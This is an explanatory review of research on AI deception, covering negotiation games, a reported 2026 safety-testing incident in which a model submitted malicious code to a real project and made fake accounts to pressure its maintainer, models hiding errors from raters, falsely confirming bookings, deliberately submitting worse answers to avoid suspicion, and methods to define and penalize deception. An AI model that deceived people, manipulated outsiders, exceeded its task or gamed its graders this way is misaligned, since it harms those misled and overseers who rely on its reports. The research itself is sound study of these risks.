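To separate lies from mistakes, the researchers read the agents' reviews of their own play. In reviews after unguided revision, Gemini chose deception 80% of the time and Qwen 60%. The agents also judged their own statements, and agents that had not been encouraged to deceive identified every deception the auditor had found. This is better evidence of intent than the wording of a bid, but an agent that recognizes a falsehood when asked to look for one may not have been aware of it when it wrote the bid. When encouraged to deceive,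 Gemini identified only 67% of its deceptions. The paper calls this self-deception, but Gemini may simply have learned to call such claims legitimate tactics.

### Fake accounts in a real project

In July 2026, a language model tried to manipulate a person who, unlike the other players in all these games, wasn't part of the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had turned on internet access and disabled the safeguards against misuse, and according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they hadn't told the models to stay off the internet.

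In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). One account posed as another person who supported the change, according to a passage from the incident report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

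Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and the task didn't reward deception itself. But the model needed the maintainer's approval for the way it had chosen to get the data, so influencing what the maintainer believed about the code became a step towards its goal. The buyer in the fruit game had the same kind of reason to mislead the seller.

The model had described the people it was targeting as "personas" belonging to the exercise. To test how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the case in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They started from a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. In one version the model continued the task, and in another it answered questions about the situation.

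With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even with 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred this from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported a conclusion that would let the task continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think training that favors finishing tasks may have caused it, but they had no access to the details of that training.

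Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol (32% of runs compared with 7%), though GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

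The newer Anthropic models may be better aligned, or they may be better at noticing a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models considered it much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is acting on a belief about its observer, so its low attack rate would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

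### What games and incidents can establish

The fake accounts are stronger evidence of deception than most of the statements in the games. A vague or false statement can be made without any intent to deceive, but a model that makes a second account to praise its own code knows that the praise isn't independent, and the account can help only if the maintainer thinks the praise is independent. This holds even if the model believed the maintainer was simulated, because it would still have been trying to give that simulated person a false belief.

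It is less clear how the model arrived at the idea. It may have predicted what the maintainer would believe and chosen its actions accordingly, as a level 1 agent does. Or it may have copied a trick that appears in many human accounts of fraud, without working out this maintainer's beliefs. The replays don't settle this, because they varied the evidence about whether the maintainer was real but not what the maintainer would see. A replay in which software approved the code automatically would be more informative. If the model stopped making fake accounts when its success no longer depended on a person's belief, that would suggest it had made them to influence a belief. Formal tests for intent rely on comparisons like this.

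Games make such comparisons easy. When Casey and colleagues told every agent that one of them was informed, most models changed their behavior, even though the scores for each outcome stayed the same. This shows how strongly the models' behavior depended on what the others knew, although the direct questions that followed may have influenced them more than any prediction of the others' beliefs. Games also let researchers compare models under the same conditions, which isn't possible with a single incident.

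A high rate of deception in a game is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere. Players in Diplomacy and Among Us expect deception, and a model may treat a fatal room as affecting only the score. In Four Bridges, telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed the behavior of only one of eight models. The July incident shows that a model can deceive people outside a game while pursuing a task unrelated to deception. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards and chosen a task that involved hacking.

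## An AI assistant graded by someone who sees only part of its work

The maintainer in the July incident could read the malicious code before refusing it. People who rate an AI assistant often see much less of what it did, perhaps only a summary or a log. Developers then use these ratings to train the assistant, so if a failure leaves no trace in the log, training can reward the assistant for hiding it.

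### A hidden error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. A rater compares pairs of attempts at a task, a program estimates from her choices how much she values each attempt, and the assistant learns to score well on that estimate. The usual theory assumes that she sees everything the assistant did and that her choice probabilities are a softmax of the attempts' true values, G. Under these assumptions, her choices provide enough information to find the best policy.

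The rater in Lang and colleagues' model sees only an observation O(s) of each attempt s. She forms a belief B about what really happened and judges the attempt by its average value under that belief:

apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), with the sum running over the attempts s′ that she considers possible

The program doesn't account for the fact that she is guessing. If a given attempt always produces the same observation, with enough comparisons training favors the policy with the highest average apparent value, whatever its true value.

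In the main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card. Installing them is worth 1 to the user. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose the user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

If the installation fails and the log shows the error, the rater values the attempt at 1 − 5 = −4. If the assistant hides the error, she sees only that the drivers were installed. The assistant may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values the attempt at −2. Hiding the failure therefore raises her estimate from −4 to −2, while the attempt's true value falls from −4 to −5.

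The table compares three policies under two sets of assumptions. "Suspicion" is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when CUDA doesn't appear in the log.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value if CUDA installs 50% of the time | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | True value if CUDA installs 10% of the time | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
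| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the grader thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, training favors hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. More generally, if she puts that chance at h, a hidden failure looks better to her than an admitted one whenever 1 − 6h > −4, which means whenever h is below 5/6, or about 83%.

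At 90% suspicion she is sure enough, but training then teaches the assistant a different mistake. The assistant should stop after the drivers when CUDA will probably fail to install, but stopping looks like a cover-up to this rater. It therefore attempts the installation anyway and shows her the error, which leaves the user 3.5 worse off. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with an artificial rater, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion that the formula predicts.

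### Two ways to go wrong

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They define both by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its apparent value is higher than the reference policy's and the rater overestimates its work by more on average. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates its work by less on average, but its true value is lower. For example, a doctoral student is overjustifying if he spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

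They prove that whenever training picks a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, and the best policy doesn't also have the highest apparent value, the chosen policy must show at least one of these failures. For any policy,

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The chosen policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy and a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the chosen policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation. Less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

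In some cases, training never favors the best policy, however much the rater trusts a silent log. Suppose an installer prints a message only when it fails. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, each is equally likely, and the rater dislikes long logs enough to subtract 1 from a success that comes with one. The best policy is to attempt the installation quietly, which is worth 2 on average. But doing nothing also produces a silent log, with no risk of an error message, so it is rated higher on average than the quiet attempt. If the rater thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, training favors doing nothing. If she thinks success is less likely than that, training favors attempting the installation with a long log.

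A rater who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, like the judge who knows the prosecutor's strategy, so the assistant would gain nothing by hiding errors. A more practical remedy is to give the learning program information about what the rater saw and believed. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, this produced the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. It can fail because raters with different values sometimes give identical ratings. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so nobody can tell from the ratings how much the rater would mind the suppression in that case.

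### When the assistant wants what the user wants

Ratings may not explain all of this behavior, because even an assistant that shares its user's goals won't always let her see everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine share a reward, to cases where neither sees everything.

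In a simple case, an assistant that shares its user's goal has no reason to hide errors. Suppose the assistant tries to install software, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine whose log is switched off. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from the experiment, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only after a success, for an average of 0.5, so the best assistant switches the log on. In general, an assistant with no private information never needs to limit what its user sees, provided she responds in the best way to its policy.

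An assistant with private knowledge may need to hide some information from a user to convey what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best policy is to leave the incompatible versions off the list. Each deletion removes information, but a user who knows the policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because she can tell which versions are compatible. If interference means leaving a user who knows the policy with less information, Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies for the assistant and user that avoids it. They also prove that the deletions become unnecessary if the assistant can tell her what it knows, though they point out that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

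The deception in their next example is harder to defend. A user is choosing between two computers that both suit ordinary processing. The assistant will later choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics, and it doesn't know which she prefers. It can find out by making one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watching which she picks. If she always picks what looks best to her at the time, this is the assistant's best policy. If she and the assistant could send each other messages, the deception would be unnecessary.

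Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That term fits the shortened list, but the assistant does deceive a user who takes the disguised computer at face value, even if for her benefit.

Human error is another reason to hold information back. One of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability, and the user chooses by softmax with β = 1. With a full manual, she knows which option is better and by how much. She picks the right one 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average payoff of 3.86. With a short summary, she knows only which is better, so she expects a difference of 4, picks correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The gain is small and depends on the softmax model, in which people make more mistakes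 when less is at stake.

### Bookings that never happened

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how training on user ratings affects language models. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

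In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false confirmations stopped, but the assistant still misled users by steering them away from booking.

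In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. Adding safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the test scores.

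Real users might have noticed sooner that they had no ticket, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiments show that a small model from 2024 can learn these behaviors from imperfect ratings, but they do not measure how common the behaviors are in products.

### What the grader rewards

A model can earn good ratings because it does what its developers want or because it has learned to do what its grader rewards. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate them by making the model believe that what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

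The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while leadership wanted the task finished by any means. It matters that the documents described both preferences, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing.

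Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the late version were 87% and 9%. The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference between its two figures came from learning that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

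The trend was less consistent in tests of coding style, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. But the increase was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two. Models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests also followed the grader more. On one measure, the gap between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

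### Why such habits spread

Attention to the grader can become common even if no developer rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates a trait's spread to how closely the trait is associated with success. The researchers trained a simple policy to choose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts, and tracked a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when it happened to accompany rewarded actions and less common when it accompanied unrewarded ones. So if reports that omit obstacles tend to get better ratings, training can make such omissions more common even though nobody asked for them.

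Training on varied tasks may favor the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 training episodes. If they come from ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 chances to earn a reward. If they come from 500 kinds, it gets about two. The general strategy can earn a reward in all 1,000 episodes either way. *Physics of RL* finds this effect in a toy model, where reward-seeking prevails if there is enough variety, even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. An honest strategy that works on every task should benefit from variety too, so this effect doesn't mean that variety is harmful overall.

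A model that understands training can also choose its actions to influence how training changes it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. A good rating helps the second kind because it preserves the behavior that earned it. Both try to please the grader while it is watching, so the experiments with o3 can't distinguish them, but the second has no reason to keep pleasing a grader that can no longer affect its goal.

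### The believed chance of getting caught

A model that weighs up deception needs an estimate of how likely the grader is to notice. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, give the threshold. Let S be the value of deceiving successfully, H the value of honesty and F the value of getting caught. An agent that puts the chance of getting caught at θ gains from deceiving if (1 − θ)S + θF is greater than H, which means if

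θ < (S − H) / (S − F)

If undetected deception is worth 100, honesty 10 and getting caught −100, the threshold is 90/200, or 45%. An agent that puts the risk of getting caught at 30% expects 70 − 30 = 40 from deceiving, more than the 10 from honesty. At 60% it expects 40 − 60 = −20, so it stays honest. The CUDA example has the same form, but the rater's suspicion replaces the chance of getting caught. A hidden failure that the rater takes for stopping is worth 1, an admitted failure −4 and a recognized cover-up −5, so the threshold is again 5/6.

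Xu and colleagues focus on agents that can hold only certain beliefs. Suppose the real risk is above 45%. An agent that can't imagine a risk that high will deceive forever, however often it gets caught, and one that can't imagine a risk below 45% will always be honest. An agent that can imagine risks on both sides of 45% will give up deception once it has tried it often enough. But it learns nothing about the risk while it is honest, so it gets no evidence against a lower estimate that would lead it to try deception again.

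In a test of this, six language models chose between honesty and a risky exploit for 50 rounds, seeing the ten latest results. A prompt made each model overconfident, pessimistic or uncertain about the risk. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to get caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when nobody ever caught them. The uncertain models deceived less as the real risk rose, but often still deceived when it was above 45%.

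Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build pessimism into a model's beliefs. Their experiment only weakly supports this, because a model that ignores ten failures in a row may just be playing the character in its prompt. Pessimism also keeps a model honest only while it doesn't know the real risk, and a capable model might work that out.

### Habit or prediction

An assistant could do everything in the CUDA example without any idea that raters exist, and so mislead people without intending to. Attempts with a hidden error got better ratings, so training made the error-hiding command more common. The log affects the rater's belief, her belief affects the rating, and the rating affects the reward. The same kinds of links made it worthwhile for the buyer to mislead the seller, but here they shape the assistant's behavior through training rather than planning. A hoverfly's stripes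 similarly make birds take it for a wasp, without any plan on the fly's part.

Habit, without planning, can explain most of the evidence about omissions and ratings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models learned to overstate their confidence while their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved. Even the model that picked out 2% of users may only have linked certain descriptions with a certain kind of answer. Its written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, but this doesn't settle whether it was planning, because Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

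The o3 results are harder to explain as habit, because the two copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. But these results concern what the grader wants, not what it knows. A student can write long essays for a teacher who likes them without thinking about what the teacher believes. In another incident, a model seems to have considered what a checker would believe. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A habit of seeking high scores doesn't explain this, since it would have led the model to hand in the perfect solution.

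The most direct test would vary only what a model believes its grader can see. Researchers could train two copies of the model on documents about its graders, as Højmark and colleagues did. Both copies would learn that graders want obstacles reported, but one would learn that graders read the full log and the other that they read only the final summary. If the two left out obstacles equally often, habit would be the better explanation. If only the second left them out, its omissions would depend on what it expected the grader to find out. Researchers could also alter a model's internal representation of the grader. In Claude Fable 5, steering against this representation changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. If the same intervention made a model report more obstacles, that would suggest it had been leaving them out with a grader in mind.

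The remedy depends on why the model leaves things out. Training on examples of full reporting should weaken a habit of leaving things out. But a model that does so when it predicts nobody will check could do well on the same examples by learning which reports people check.

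## Objectives that forbid causing false beliefs

An assistant trained on examples of full reporting still gains as much from hiding an obstacle. A designer could instead change the objective so that other agents' false beliefs bring the assistant no reward, or have a program reject any plan that relies on such beliefs. Both approaches need a definition of deception that a program can apply.

### A defender who may be weak

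*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, defines deception in terms of cause and effect. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, implements that definition as a program and tests two remedies for deception. In its war game, a defender is strong with probability 90% and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He chooses to defend or retreat, and an attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack.

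The attacker scores 1 if she attacks a weak defender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender scores 2 if she doesn't attack, plus 1 if he defends when strong or retreats when weak. The table gives a weak defender's payoffs.

| Weak defender's choice | She attacks | She doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 0 | 2 |

In equilibrium, the defender defends whether he is strong or weak, and the attacker attacks only if he retreats. Bluffing gives a weak defender a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The attacker has no reason to attack someone who defends, because nine out of ten such defenders are strong.

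A causal game represents this with the kind of diagram that Everitt and colleagues use to find incentives. One arrow runs from his type to his choice, another from his choice to hers, and others from his type and both choices to the payoffs. A program can fix any variable in the diagram and compute what the players would then do. It can check each part of the definition this way, so it needs information only about how the players behave, not about what they are thinking.

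Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. When a weak defender defends, the attacker holds back. She would also have held back if she had seen that he was strong, but would have attacked if she had seen that he was weak. She therefore falsely believes that he is strong.

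An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test whether a weak defender intends the attacker to hold back, suppose she were certain to hold back whatever he did. He would then get 3 from retreating and 2 from defending, so he would retreat. He defends in the real game only to prevent an attack, so he intends her to hold back.

The defender deceives the attacker about a proposition if he intentionally causes her decision, she falsely believes the proposition, and he doesn't believe it. A weak defender also meets the last condition, because he defends whatever his type, so his behavior doesn't amount to a belief that he is strong. He doesn't have to believe that he is weak, so the definition also covers someone who tells a driver that a bridge is safe with no idea whether it is.

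### Reasons and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops the test of intention further. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

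People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. A donor may want to help, to look generous and to pay less tax. The full test therefore considers sets of outcomes together. A set counts as intended only if guaranteeing all of it would make another action just as good, and guaranteeing any smaller part of it would not. The newsletter that comes with the donation doesn't count as intended, because the donor would give the same amount without it.

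This test distinguishes a bluff from a careless step. If the woman in the hall were certain to wait at door B, a man who was bluffing would stop stepping to the right, but a careless walker would still step right as often as before. The test also gives a formal basis for replaying the July incident with software in the maintainer's place.

A planner can pass the test while knowingly leaving someone with a false belief, as long as the belief isn't one of its reasons for acting. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude such side effects, which lawyers sometimes treat as a form of indirect intent.

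The definition is also too broad, because it ignores how confident a belief is. The attacker correctly believes, both before and after the defender defends, that he is 90% likely to be strong. The definition still counts her as deceived whenever he turns out to be weak. Taken literally, it also implies that the prosecutor deceives the judge about the 30 innocent defendants who are convicted, even though the judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. An objective based on this definition would therefore rule out some concealment as well as deception.

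### Removing the reward for influence

One remedy is to train the agent as though its actions had no effect on the other player's decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the general method for parts of the world that they call "delicate," meaning that they are easy to manipulate and that it is hard to say what state they should be in. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent scores each action a by

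expected reward if it takes a, but the delicate state develops as it would have after a default action

In one illustration, an agent earns 1 for completing an errand by a long path and 10 by a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person would stay on the short path whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them.

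Suppose the man in the hall plans as though the observer will toss a coin to choose a door, whatever he does. The even chance of a meeting then adds the equivalent of three steps to every route. His totals are 9 for stepping left, 9 for stepping ahead and 11 for stepping right, so he no longer bluffs. But the objective also removes his reason to inform her, because stepping left is now no better than stepping ahead, even if he would like to meet her.

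Sahbane and colleagues found the same two effects. In the war game, they removed the arrow from the defender's choice to the attacker's. The defender could then affect only the point he gets for doing what suits his type, so he learned to retreat when weak. Against the equilibrium attacker, his average payoff fell from 2.9 to 2.8, and the attacker's rose from 0.9 to 1.

In their other game, an adviser knows which of three numbers is correct and names one to a client, who then bets on a number. The adviser usually gains when the client wins, but one time in ten he would gain more if she bet on the next number along. Without a remedy, he names the wrong number on those occasions. Following his advice is still her best strategy, since it is right 90% of the time. When the arrow is removed, he gains nothing from any message, so he learns nothing and she has to guess.

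The method also has trouble with beliefs that change easily by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. Protecting the users' preferences slowed this change without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy. However, users' interests drifted even when the system recommended articles at random. Similarly, an assistant with nothing to gain from misleading people could still mislead them by writing carelessly.

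A designer also has to estimate how the protected beliefs would have developed without the agent's influence. Experiments alone generally can't reveal this beyond a single step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. In the simple case of the recommender described earlier, which learned from a frozen model of its user's opinions, the designer assumes that those opinions would have stayed the same.

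### Blocking deceptive policies

The alternative is to let the agent influence people but reject any policy that meets the definition of deception. Sahbane and colleagues call their version "shielding". The program starts with a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better one, the program checks all the conditions for deception in every possible situation, using the current safe policy for comparison. If the new policy passes, it replaces the old one.

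| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Deceives and earns the most | Deceives and earns the most |
| Path-specific objective | Doesn't deceive and earns the most an honest policy can | Doesn't deceive but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Doesn't deceive and earns the most an honest policy can | Doesn't deceive and earns the most an honest policy can |

The shielded adviser always names the correct number because the shield leaves his reward for helping the client intact. Keeping that reward is an advantage, since an assistant that can't gain by influencing anyone has no reason to teach, warn or persuade them.

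The shielded policies were bound to count as non-deceptive, though, because the shield checked each one against the same definition that the researchers used to judge the result. Each game has a single round, and the other player's strategy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every situation may be impossible in larger problems, and that the method needs a safe policy to start from. The shield also checks only the proposition its designer chooses, so an adviser shielded against deception about the winning number could still lie about the odds.

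### Penalizing a listener's errors

Language models have too many possible conversations for an exhaustive check. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, instead measured how much a conversation increased the listener's errors:

belief misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of the speaker's turns

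The error in the listener's beliefs is their total distance from a list of true facts, such as the features of a house. A separate language model estimates those beliefs from the conversation. In a test with 20 people and 60 conversations, this error correlated with human ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the number of false statements.

The researchers then used the measure to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that played a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

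| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model trained on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Base model trained by reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the last result as a 77.6% reduction without a significant sacrifice in performance. But task success was about a quarter lower than for the instruction-trained model, although results varied widely between conversations. Imitating filtered conversations reduced misalignment less but left task success unchanged. Asking a model to be honest was unreliable. A larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75 for misalignment.

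### Silence, misleading truths and honest mistakes

This measure takes no account of what the speaker intended or believed. Several other definitions also leave out intention, because researchers disagree about whether AI systems have any. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, calls a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could.
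- The action is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
- The receiver's belief doesn't match the sender's.

The survey bases this on theories of animal signaling, in which a hoverfly's stripes can deceive a bird. But the last condition still requires an observer to know what the sender believes.

Suppose a house's basement floods every winter. The seller wants a high price, and the buyer ends up thinking the basement is always dry. The table shows how three definitions apply.

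| What the seller does | Causal definition | Definition in the survey | Increase in the buyer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the floods and says nothing, so she goes on assuming it is dry | Deception, compared with telling her | Deception | None |
| Says truthfully that it stayed dry all summer, so that she will think it never floods | Deception | Deception | Counts against him |
| Says it never floods, and believes it | Not deception | Not deception | Counts against him |

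Philosophers disagree about whether staying silent can be deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, some count letting a person keep a false belief as deception, and some also count keeping a true belief from her. Others reply that leaving someone ignorant isn't the same as deceiving her. If an objective penalizes a seller only for increasing a buyer's errors, he can stay silent without penalty even when he has a duty to speak. Penalizing him for all the errors she has at the end would make him correct mistakes he didn't cause.

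Withholding information is also hard to detect, because a program that checks messages would miss it. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulation, without mentioning deception in the prompts. In 61% to 93% of the rounds that the researchers classed as planned deception, the agents withheld information and sent no deceptive message.

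A rule against false statements would also miss misleading truths, which appear to be an effective way to deceive. *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents* (Starace and Soule, 2026) describes a system that steers other language-model agents in a text-based role-playing game towards actions that go against their aims. In 88.5% of its successful deceptions, the system used true statements framed to mislead. *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026) reports that only 10.5% involved fabricated claims, and that the share of games in which the targets did well fell from 71.6% to 57.8%. The researchers designed the system to deceive, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people with the truth.

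The main reason to consider what the speaker believes is to distinguish deception from honest mistakes. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, use "banal" deception for any false, inaccurate or misleading information from a language model, including honest errors. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) instead requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. A user may be equally misinformed either way, but more accurate training data could fix an honest error, whereas it might only help a deceptive model choose better falsehoods.

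The survey distinguishes deception from error by whether false signals recur in similar situations, affect what the receiver does, and become more likely as they become more useful to the sender. These signs can be checked without judging intention, though the last is close to a test of intention because it concerns whether the behavior depends on its payoff. The definitions still give different results for a habit that training has rewarded, such as hiding error messages from a rater who sees only the log. This would be deception under the survey's definition, but not under the causal test if the trained assistant went on hiding errors even when it was certain of a good rating.

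### False beliefs that people accept

Even with a perfect test for deception, an objective that forbids it would rule out some things that people want, such as planning a surprise party or bluffing in poker. According to the encyclopedia, Hugo Grotius, a 17th-century legal philosopher, held that a lie in the strict sense violates the listener's right to judge for herself. He thought that someone who has agreed to hear untruths has given up that right, and that the speaker can sometimes reasonably presume this consent, as when someone comforts a sick friend with a falsehood.

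Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about deception within a team searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, a searcher falsely reports that an area is clear so that a teammate will search elsewhere. In another, the searcher explains a roundabout route by saying that one door is blocked, which is false but simpler than listing all the real obstacles. Each participant imagined deceiving a human teammate, imagined deceiving a robot, or judged a robot that deceived a human.

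Participants were split on the false report, and few took a middle position. The false explanation was more popular, and about 60% approved of it when the teammate was a robot. Support for the explanation disappeared when participants learned that the teammate would find out, unless the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, participants judged a robot that deceived a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so.

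These answers are weak evidence that people would accept such lies from a real robot. Participants were told in the questions that the false information helped the team, and none of them had to rely on a report that an unsearched area was clear. Those who approved most were imagining themselves deceiving a machine. Because there was no consensus, a designer also can't decide whether to allow such lies by asking what most people accept.

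People's tolerance of a robot's lie also depends on what the lie is about. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* distinguishes lies about the outside world, hidden abilities and faked abilities. People tended to accept a lie about the outside world, in which a robot spared an elderly woman pain by telling her that her dead husband was alive. They were much less tolerant of robots that hid or faked abilities. According to Cyprus Mail's *if robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 23.6% offered a justification for a cleaning robot that secretly recorded videos, and 27.1% thought it was acceptable for a factory robot to complain of feeling sore.

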